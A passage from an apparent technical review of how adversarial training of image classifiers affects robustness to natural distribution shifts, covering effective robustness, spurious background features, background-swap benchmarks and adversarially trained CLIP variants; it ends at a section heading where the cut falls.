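Here acc₁ is model f's clean accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy. β comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models' results after converting every accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)). A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

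They also define relative robustness, τ, as the change in accuracy on the shifted test set due to the training method. A method can have a positive ρ and a negative τ when it lowers clean accuracy a lot and lowers shifted accuracy by less than the line predicts. Users of the model are still worse off in that case.

A rough version of this check is possible with the ARES-Bench scores because the adversarially trained ResNet-152 has almost the same clean accuracy as VGG19 with standard training.

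| Test set | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial | VGG19, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| ObjectNet | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-V | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.5 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.9 | 29.9 | 17.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.3 | 16.7 | 2.8 |

On ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, the adversarially trained network does about as well as VGG19, so its lower clean accuracy can account for nearly all of its drop in performance. It does far better than VGG19 on the three style sets. The adversarially trained ConvNext-L is about 2 points worse on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V than a standard ResNet-152 of equal clean accuracy. The models in these pairs also differ in architecture, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence that adversarial training does harm beyond lowering clean accuracy.

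Most of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lost on new viewpoints and backgrounds seems to be part of a general decline that also lowers their accuracy on clean images. In fog, they lost far more than their lower clean accuracy could explain.

### What beats the trend

Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on newly collected photographs very well. A line fitted to standard models explains almost all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Robustness interventions, including adversarial training and special augmentation, rarely raised a model's accuracy above this line. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-50s adversarially trained at 4/255 and 8/255 were 0.5 and 1.4 points above it, but their clean accuracies were only 62.4% and 47.9%. Training on much more data was the main exception, though the best such model only reduced the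 usual drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Results on synthetic tests were a poor predictor of which models would do well on new photographs. Among the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

Adversarial training beat the trend on two kinds of test, one of which was ImageNet-R. There, a model that combined PGD training with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. This is consistent with the finding in ARES-Bench that the gains on changed styles are real gains in accuracy.

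The other was video, where a model has to classify a frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same, and fails if it gets any of them wrong. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the trend on one video set and 4.9 on the other. It makes sense that training against small changes would help with small differences between frames. But for ResNet-50s, the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the standard model was usually still the better choice.

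The video results also show that treating robustness as a single property can be misleading. On the first video set, effective robustness to changes between frames correlated at 0.84 with robustness to attacks but at −0.64 with robustness to fog, so models that gave steadier answers from frame to frame tended to do worse in fog.

### Later analyses

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *RobustBench* that, among their CIFAR-10 models, those with higher adversarial robustness also tended to be more accurate on newly sampled images and on images from a different source. The more robust models were often more accurate on clean images too, and Croce and colleagues did not subtract the effect of clean accuracy. Their result seems at first to conflict with that of Taori and colleagues, but they consider the two sets of conclusions to be in qualitative agreement.

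Croce and colleagues also tested whether models become less confident when an image belongs to none of the classes they were trained on, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Training against ℓ∞ attacks made models worse at this, while ℓ2 training left them about as good as a standard model. A system that relies on low confidence to detect unfamiliar scenes could therefore miss more of them after ℓ∞ training.

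*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) extended the work of Taori and colleagues to newer models. Of more than 200 models, only three kept at least 90% of their accuracy under natural shifts, all of them large models pre-trained on images and text, and none did so under artificial shifts. The comparison includes one ResNet-50 that combines adversarial training with random noise, though it wasn't designed to study adversarial training. This model kept 65% of its accuracy under artificial shifts and 39% under natural ones. A standard ResNet-34 kept 47% and 42%, so the adversarially trained model did better only under artificial shifts.

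Another limitation of most of these test sets is that they contain only one degree of change. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model's advantage under some shift can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger. An average over ObjectNet's random viewpoints can't show the angle at which a model starts to fail. Some shifts are also harder than others. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that models had more difficulty with spurious correlations, such as a background that usually accompanies an object in the training images, than with other shifts, even when those other shifts were combined.

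### Are robust features human-like?

The ObjectNet and ImageNet-V scores count against the idea that adversarial training helps with new viewpoints. The argument for it is that people recognise a chair from almost any angle, and adversarially trained models seem to use more human-like features than standard ones, such as shape, so they should generalise more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the premise that these models use more human-like features in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

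They took four adversarially trained models that also appear in ARES-Bench (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNext-L and Swin-L) and created images on which pairs of them disagreed:

1. Choose two of the models and two of eight classes, for example lion and race car.
2. Produce a picture with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet.
3. Score the picture by how confidently one model labels it a lion and the other a race car.
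4. Adjust the generator's input with an evolutionary search to raise the score, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search at least eight times from different starting points and keep the three most divisive pictures.

This gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image. Each person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85.0–86.8% of the time. The models matched people's choices on only 48.6–51.3% of the images made to target those models, which is no better than chance. The models' rate of agreement hardly changed for images on which all ten people agreed.

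These near-chance scores are partly a result of the test's design. Each image was made for two models that give opposite answers on it, so each person's choice must agree with exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be 50%. The scores do show that no model did clearly better than the rest. In simulations, a model whose predictions matched people's choice probabilities reached about 86% on the images made to target it.

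Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to create the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a general mismatch, but the images were chosen to make robust models disagree, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs. Models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

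The study tested no models with standard training, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought models closer to human judgement. Earlier work cited by Reznik and colleagues suggests that it does. In experiments with small images, people tended to agree with the robust model when it and a standard model disagreed. Robust models can therefore be more human-like than standard models and still draw the boundaries between classes in quite different places from people.

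Better results on changed styles don't imply closer agreement with people either. The adversarially trained ViT-B beats the ResNet-101 by 50.7% to 42.9% on ImageNet-R and by 22.2% to 15.2% on Stylized-ImageNet. But on images designed to make other models disagree, the ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than the ViT-B did.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only constrains a model's answers within a small distance of its training photographs, here 4/255 per pixel value. Farther away, it doesn't directly constrain the boundaries between classes. Photographing a chair from above instead of from the front changes most pixel values by much more than 4/255.

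## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet, but those scores can't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar backgrounds. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) use a simple theory and several experiments to argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on backgrounds.

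The theory distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. In an image of a ship, the hull is a core feature and the surrounding water is a spurious one. Several earlier papers had attributed adversarial examples to spurious features that an attacker can easily manipulate. If they were right, adversarial training should make a model rely less on such features.

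### Dividing the attacker's budget

Suppose a model recognises ships by the hull alone. An attacker with a fixed budget can then use all of it on the hull. If the model also uses the water, the attacker has to divide the budget and does less damage to each cue. The water predicts the label less well than the hull on clean images, but it helps when the attacker targets the hull and leaves the water intact. If the model used only the water, the attacker would target the water and leave the hull intact. Adversarial training therefore leads the model to use both cues, and to give the water, which is the spurious cue, more weight as the budget grows.

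This argument works only if disturbing one cue leaves less budget for the others. That is true under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the combined size of all changes. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every value by up to ε at once, so disturbing an extra cue doesn't weaken the attack on the others.

### The loss under attack

Moayeri and colleagues prove their result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number Y from a vector X of m features. The features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true relationship is Y = ⟨X, θ^opt⟩ + W, where ⟨X, θ^opt⟩ is the sum of each feature times its true weight, and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Every spurious feature has a true weight of zero.

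A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩. The attacker adds a change δ to the features, with ‖δ‖_p at most ε, to make the squared error as large as possible. By Theorem 1, the average loss under this attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,\qquad \sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^{T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$$

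Here σ_θ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.798, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.363. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the dual of the attack norm ℓp, so 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, and moves it in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. The worst squared error on one example is therefore (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
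2. Without an attack, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_θ. Its average square is σ_θ² and its average absolute value is c₁σ_θ.
3. Expanding the square and averaging gives σ_θ² + 2c₁σ_θε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q², which rearranges into the theorem.

Without an attacker, ε is zero and the loss is σ_θ², so the best weights are the true ones and the model ignores spurious features. When there is an attacker, reducing the weight norm also lowers the loss, so a model may do better with a smaller norm even if its ordinary error is larger.

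### A two-feature example

This example illustrates Theorem 1 with numbers that don't come from the paper. It has one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label equals the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that splits its weight equally between the two.

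| Attack | Core only, weights (1, 0) | Split, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 0.340 | 0.301 |

Splitting the weight raises the ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.06. Under ℓ2, it also shortens the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so the attacker can move the prediction by 0.35 instead of 0.5. That reduction more than makes up for the larger ordinary error. Under ℓ∞, splitting gives no extra protection to offset the larger error, because the absolute weights add up to 1 in both models.

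The last row multiplies the spurious feature by three and divides its weight by three. The split model's predictions on clean data stay the same, but its absolute weights now add up to only 0.67. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.5 has less effect on a feature that naturally varies three times as much, so the spurious feature becomes worth using again.

These weights are not optimal, but optimizing them for each model leads to the same conclusion. The best model that uses only the core feature has a loss of about 0.32 under either norm. Under ℓ2, weights of about (0.70, 0.24) lower the loss to 0.26. Under ℓ∞, any weight on the spurious feature increases the loss when the scales are equal, but with the tripled feature the best mixture lowers the loss to 0.28.

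Using the spurious feature increases error when it is no longer correlated with the core feature. If the two features become independent at test time, the split model's error without an attack rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues ran their own simulations with five features, two of them core. As ε grew, ℓ2 training put a larger share of the squared weights on the spurious features, but ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale. The researchers then broke the correlations by randomly changing how the spurious features depended on the core ones. Models that could use all five features were consistently more vulnerable to this change than models restricted to the core features.

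### What the linear theory leaves out

Other work on linear models supports the role of the attack norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with two standard ways of keeping weights small. Training against ℓ2 attacks behaves much like ridge regression, which spreads weight over correlated features, while training against ℓ∞ attacks behaves much like the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from ℓ∞ training and the Lasso were almost indistinguishable.

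Using fewer features is not always safer. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes a related effect, in which ℓ∞ training makes a model rely mainly on a small part of the input and so makes it less reliable when noise or an obstruction covers part of the picture.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. This is a reasonable simplification for an object and its background, but not for an object's shape and color, which occupy the same pixels. The theorem also describes the average loss over the whole distribution, and results can differ with a limited training set. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when a linear model has more weights than training examples, every radius ε below a certain threshold allows the same solution, which fits the training data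 exactly with the smallest dual norm. Increasing ε within that range therefore need not change the model.

In this theory, standard training never uses spurious features because their true weights are zero, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero. But standard image networks already use backgrounds, so the theory can't rule out that adversarial training sometimes reduces this reliance.

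### Corruptions and ObjectNet

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models from a public release, half of them ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s. For each architecture, they used five models trained at ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five at ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and compared them with a standard model.

Moayeri and colleagues first divided each model's accuracy on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet by its clean accuracy. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly constant across models, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They attribute this difference to backgrounds. A corruption such as blur affects both object and background but keeps the object in its original setting, while ObjectNet's photographs often show objects in unfamiliar settings.

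Their conclusion that adversarial training hurts robustness to natural shifts "only" when spurious correlations are broken is too strong. Their ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but omit the weather group, which includes fog. Synthetic fog leaves every object in front of its original background, yet adversarially trained ImageNet models lost far more accuracy in fog than their lower clean accuracy could explain.

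The ObjectNet result is also weaker than it seems, because the ratio falls for less accurate standard models too. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 did about as well on ObjectNet as a standard VGG19 of similar clean accuracy. One would therefore expect lower clean accuracy to come with a lower ratio, even without any extra reliance on backgrounds.

### Swapping the background

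Tests that change only the background are better evidence. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made one such test, ImageNet-9, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. It has nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In the Mixed-Same version, each new background comes from another image of the same class, while in Mixed-Rand it comes from an image of a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so comparing them separates the effect of a misleading background from that of the editing. The difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, was 6 to 14 percentage points for standard ImageNet models.

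In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models had larger background gaps than their standard baselines. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the background was random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

Lower clean accuracy could again explain part of this, because Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models were more robust to changed backgrounds. But it can't easily explain the difference between the norms, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models form pairs with similar clean accuracies. For example, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3 has a clean accuracy of 62.8%, and the one trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 has 63.9%. If accuracy were the only cause, the two groups should have similar gaps.

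The Waterbirds dataset gives similar results. It shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and a model has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, but in the test set it matches only half the time. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these images. On mismatched backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than the baseline did. In both background tests, the gaps grew almost steadily with the radius.

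Every final layer was trained on the same biased images, so Waterbirds partly measures how easily a classifier can detect the background from a network's features. The results are less direct evidence of how much the original ImageNet classifier relied on backgrounds.

Results on other architectures were mostly similar. Five further networks, including a VGG and a DenseNet, showed the same effects with an ℓ2 radius of 3. The background gap of a wider ResNet-50 was 50% larger with an ℓ2 radius of 5 than with standard training. However, some ℓ∞ versions of that wider network had smaller gaps than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that these models may have had less accuracy to lose, but they also say that their theory doesn't explain cases where reliance on spurious features falls.

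### A spurious cue that helps against attacks

The theory assumes that spurious features can protect a model from attacks. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues added an artificial cue to CIFAR-10. They raised the red values in most images of five classes and the green values in most images of the other five, and swapped the two colors for the remaining images. They then used standard training on versions of the data in which the cue's reliability varied, and attacked each model on test images with the same mixture of colors as its training images.

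The model was more accurate under attack when the cue was more reliable, and this advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. This fits the argument about feature scale. The color shift was a quarter of the full pixel range, eight times the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so an attacker limited to that radius can't remove it. A large, consistent cue can make a model harder to attack even though it has nothing to do with what the object is, but this benefit lasts only as long as the cue matches the label.

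### Adding noise to the object or the background

A different approach leaves the background in place but makes it harder to see. In an earlier paper, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added Gaussian noise either to the object or to everything around it. If noise on the object does more damage, the model must depend more on the object. They summarise the difference as relative foreground sensitivity:

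$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so the measure runs from −1 to 1 and can be compared across models that differ in general resistance to noise. For example, accuracies of 80% with background noise and 60% with object noise give a value of 0.33.

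Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group of models, well below standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the background was replaced with plain grey. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer, did not show this difference, since they overlapped with the objects to a similar extent for all groups of models. A developer who relied on them could therefore miss a stronger dependence on backgrounds.

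Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that the radius made little difference, while Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, who tested more models, found that sensitivity to the object fell as the ℓ2 radius grew. The later paper also used a second dataset, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten broad ones. On that dataset, ℓ2 training again reduced sensitivity to core features, but ℓ∞ training didn't. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that feature scale explains the difference. With ten classes, backgrounds tend to be very different, so an attacker needs a large change to make one look like another, whereas with 1,000 classes many backgrounds are similar and a smaller change is enough. The paper does not measure these scales, so this remains a conjecture.

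### Editing photographs with image generators

Cut-and-paste images look artificial, so newer tests use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to produce more natural backgrounds. For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 animal photographs this way. A standard ResNet-50 scored 92.7% on the original photographs, and an adversarially trained one scored 82.0%. The table shows how many points each lost when the background changed.

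| New background | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler texture | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| More complex texture | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Random background from another image | 13.34 | 15.25 |
| Background optimised to mislead a classifier | 29.92 | 37.87 |

The random backgrounds match the theory most closely because they break the pairing between object and setting. On these, the adversarially trained network lost 18.6% of its original accuracy and the standard one lost 14.4%. It lost less than the standard network on simpler backgrounds, so it isn't more sensitive to every change of background. When the animal shrank to 5% of the picture, the adversarially trained network lost 25.5 points of accuracy and the standard one lost 21.3. This may be because the background filled more of the image, but it could equally be because the animal lost detail.

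Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, also report large losses for adversarially trained ResNets on generated backgrounds. They started from photographs that a group of standard networks mostly classified correctly, which puts other kinds of network at a disadvantage. On backgrounds optimised to fool a standard ResNet-50, adversarially trained models did better when trained at larger radii. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the adversarially trained network did worse than the standard one. The two tests used different classifiers to create the misleading backgrounds, and a model's resistance to such backgrounds may depend on which classifier they were optimised to fool.

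### When ℓ∞ training reduces the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identified conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations make a model rely less on spurious features. Unlike the earlier theory, theirs starts from a standard model that already uses the spurious feature, so its reliance can decrease as well as increase.

They study a classifier with two possible labels. A core attribute always matches the label, while a spurious one matches it with probability ζ. Each attribute produces a noisy feature whose values form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters, relative to the noise, determines how easy the attribute is to recognise. They call this separability and define it as

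$$m=\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where the clusters are centred on μ and −μ and Σ is the covariance of the noise. For a single feature with a noise variance of 1, centres at ±2 give a separability of 4. A classifier using only that feature would be wrong 2.3% of the time. Centres at ±1 give a separability of 1 and an error rate of 15.9%.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the attacks keep changing together. Wang and colleagues therefore use a simpler procedure:

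1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Use that classifier to create one adversarial perturbation for each training example.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Compare both classifiers on clean test data where the spurious attribute matches the label only half the time.

Adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one. This is consistent with the findings of Moayeri and colleagues. But when the correlation was moderate, training with small ℓ∞ perturbations increased accuracy for a wide range of separabilities. It could help even with a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to separate. Training with ℓ2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit.

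A calculation suggests why separability matters under ℓ∞. Suppose the core clusters have their centres at ±2 and the spurious ones at ±1, and an attack shifts every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class. The core centres move to ±1.8 and keep 90% of their separation, while the spurious centres move to ±0.8 and keep only 80%. The attack weakens the spurious cue more, so the second classifier gains less from using it. If the spurious clusters were farther apart than the core ones, the attack would weaken the core cue more. An ℓ2 attack instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier, so the two features shift by different amounts.

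Whether adversarial training increases or reduces reliance on backgrounds therefore depends on the norm, the strength of the spurious correlation, and how easily the model can separate each feature. It also depends on the perturbation radius, since the benefit with a moderate correlation appeared for small perturbations. These conditions could explain why ℓ2 training consistently increased the background gap in Moayeri and colleagues' tests, while ℓ∞ training had mixed results.

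Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation on photographs. Wang and colleagues checked their theory only on synthetic Gaussian data with two features and a linear classifier. Their results held when they replaced the simplified procedure with ordinary adversarial training, but they point out that separability is hard to measure in real images. A developer therefore can't use these conditions to predict whether ℓ∞ training will make a pedestrian detector rely more or less on the street around a person. Testing the detector before and after retraining, with the same people in front of matching and mismatched backgrounds, would measure the change directly.

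## Pre-training and data augmentation as ways to reduce the losses

Most of the networks in these tests learned from a single labelled dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A different training recipe might avoid their losses, unless the losses are an unavoidable result of resisting small pixel changes. A network that withstood attacks and also matched a comparable standard network in fog, in low contrast and on unfamiliar backgrounds would show that the losses are avoidable. Several methods achieve part of this.

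### Making CLIP resist attacks

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and training makes the vectors of matching images and captions similar. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

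CLIP does well on unfamiliar photographs but has no resistance to attacks. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks with ε = 4/255 reduced a standard CLIP model's accuracy to 0% on all 15 datasets.

Adversarial training often takes 5 to 10 times more compute, which is a serious obstacle for a model of this size. Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, therefore start from the finished CLIP and briefly fine-tune its image encoder on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA uses the labels: the attacker makes each image match the wrong class caption, and training adjusts the encoder so that the right one matches again. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new encoder f_θ to minimise

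$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

The new encoder should thus give an attacked image the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one.

Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training throughout pre-training and called the result ΔCLIP. For a batch of N images and captions, let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j. CLIP's loss is

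$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a learned constant. The first term rewards an image for being closer to its own caption than to the others, and the second does the same for captions. The attacker changes the images within the limit to raise this loss, so that images match the wrong captions.

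ΔCLIP was trained on about 5.8 billion image samples in three stages. Over these stages, the image resolution increased from 112 × 112 to 336 × 336 pixels, and the number of PGD steps in the attack increased from two to four. The attack radius was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the third. The text encoder was pre-trained on clean data and stayed frozen throughout.

### How much accuracy the robust CLIP models lose

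The table gives Wang and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies in percent. OpenCLIP is a standard model the same size as CLIP but trained on a different collection of images. EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
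| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 59.9 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 39.6 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.5 | 40.6 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 19.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 68.3 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 62.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 22.5 | 37.8 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0 | | 17.4 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 42.5 | 60.0 |

(The zero for CLIP under attack comes from a version with higher-resolution input.)

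At 4/255, FARE loses 25 points on ObjectNet and TeCoA loses 29, although neither loses more than 5 on ImageNet. At 2/255, TeCoA loses 21 points on ObjectNet but gains 5 on ImageNet, so a developer who checked it only on ImageNet would see an improvement. In ARES-Bench, lower clean accuracy explained most of the losses on ObjectNet, but it can't explain the losses of FARE and TeCoA.

Adversarial training raised most ARES-Bench models' accuracy on ImageNet-R, which tests changed styles, but both fine-tuning methods lowered CLIP's accuracy on it. CLIP already recognises drawings and sculptures well, so it has less to gain from relying more on shape.

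Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, which is far less varied than CLIP's original training data. For TeCoA, it's hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the attacks, since fine-tuning on ImageNet labels could narrow CLIP's abilities even without attacks. The cause is clearer for FARE, because with ε = 0 its training loss starts at zero and training would leave the encoder unchanged. FARE's performance losses must therefore come from training on attacked images, though more varied images might have made them smaller.

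ΔCLIP beats the fine-tuned models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and it resists attacks better. Compared with the original CLIP, it scores 6 points lower on ObjectNet and 25 points lower on ImageNet-A, but higher on ImageNet-R and sketches.

These comparisons don't isolate the training method, because ΔCLIP is a larger model with higher-resolution input, different training images and partly synthetic captions. Each of these differences can matter a lot. Raising the original CLIP's resolution to 336 pixels, the same as ΔCLIP's, lifts its accuracy to 71.7% on ObjectNet and 77.5% on ImageNet-A. OpenCLIP, without any adversarial training, scores 24 points below CLIP on ImageNet-A, and ΔCLIP nearly matches OpenCLIP. Whether ΔCLIP shows a loss on ImageNet-A therefore depends on which standard model is the baseline. A fair test would need a standard model with ΔCLIP's architecture, data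 and captions, and Wang and colleagues don't include one in their comparison.

The drop on EuroSAT is harder to attribute to the training data. Two standard models trained on different images both score about 62%, while ΔCLIP scores 38% despite its larger size. Wang and colleagues propose ΔCLIP as a drop-in replacement for CLIP in many cases, but this evidently doesn't extend to satellite images. None of the test sets in the table contains synthetic fog or reduced contrast, so ΔCLIP's good results don't show whether pre-training prevents those losses.

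The choice of encoder also affects larger systems such as LLaVA, an assistant that passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. LLaVA scored 37.0% on questions about text in pictures with the standard encoder, 19.5% with TeCoA, 26.2% with FARE and 42.7% with ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole assistant. The model collapsed when it used the standard encoder. With ΔCLIP, the strongest version of this training raised accuracy on general visual questions under attack at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%.

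### An audit of the fine-tuned models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on difficult images without pixel-level attacks. Six were versions of CLIP, four fine-tuned with FARE and two with TeCoA. As a group, these six scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than standard CLIP. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word physically attached, such as a sticker naming another object.

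Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP models "can amplify natural adversarial vulnerabilities". The ImageNet-A result mainly confirms the losses that Wang and colleagues measured. RTA-100 adds a different kind of failure, since CLIP tends to rely on written words more than on the object itself. Training against small pixel changes does not discourage this. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the models' answers suggested that the fine-tuned versions were still sensitive to text.

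A third test used generated pictures of animals. A genetic algorithm repeatedly recombined the words in a prompt, such as one about dogs stretching on a foggy day, and kept the prompts whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. Standard CLIP scored 38.3% on the resulting images. Because the search selected for failures and changed many words together, this figure doesn't measure the effect of fog alone.

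SigLIP2, a family of models given ordinary training on a very large image collection, did best overall. Jia and colleagues recommend rethinking adversarial fine-tuning, but their audit didn't include ΔCLIP, so their results aren't evidence against adversarial pre-training.

### AutoAugment

Data augmentation can prepare a network for changed images with less computation. AutoAugment searches automatically for a policy of random image operations, such as shearing, rotation and color changes, each with its own probability and strength. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with AutoAugment, after removing the contrast and brightness operations because they resemble corruptions in the test set.

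| Training | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | mCE | Accuracy on fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3 | 100 | 90.0 |
| Adversarial | 81.0 | 108 | 72.6 |
| AutoAugment | 86 | 64 | 95 |

AutoAugment raises average accuracy by more than adversarial training does, and it also improves accuracy on fog. A network can therefore become much more robust to corruptions overall without getting worse on fog. The test slightly favors AutoAugment, because other operations in its usual set, such as evening out the brightness values in an image, also change contrast and may have indirectly prepared the network for fog.

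AutoAugment's training contains no adversarial examples, so there is little reason to expect the network to withstand attacks. A model can handle distribution shift well and still fail under attack, as CLIP does with 69% accuracy on ObjectNet but 0% under attack. On this evidence, AutoAugment is the better choice for a developer whose model only needs to handle bad weather. If the model also needs to resist attacks, the developer could combine augmentation with adversarial training, as Kireev and colleagues did with AugMix.

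### Separate normalisation in AdvProp

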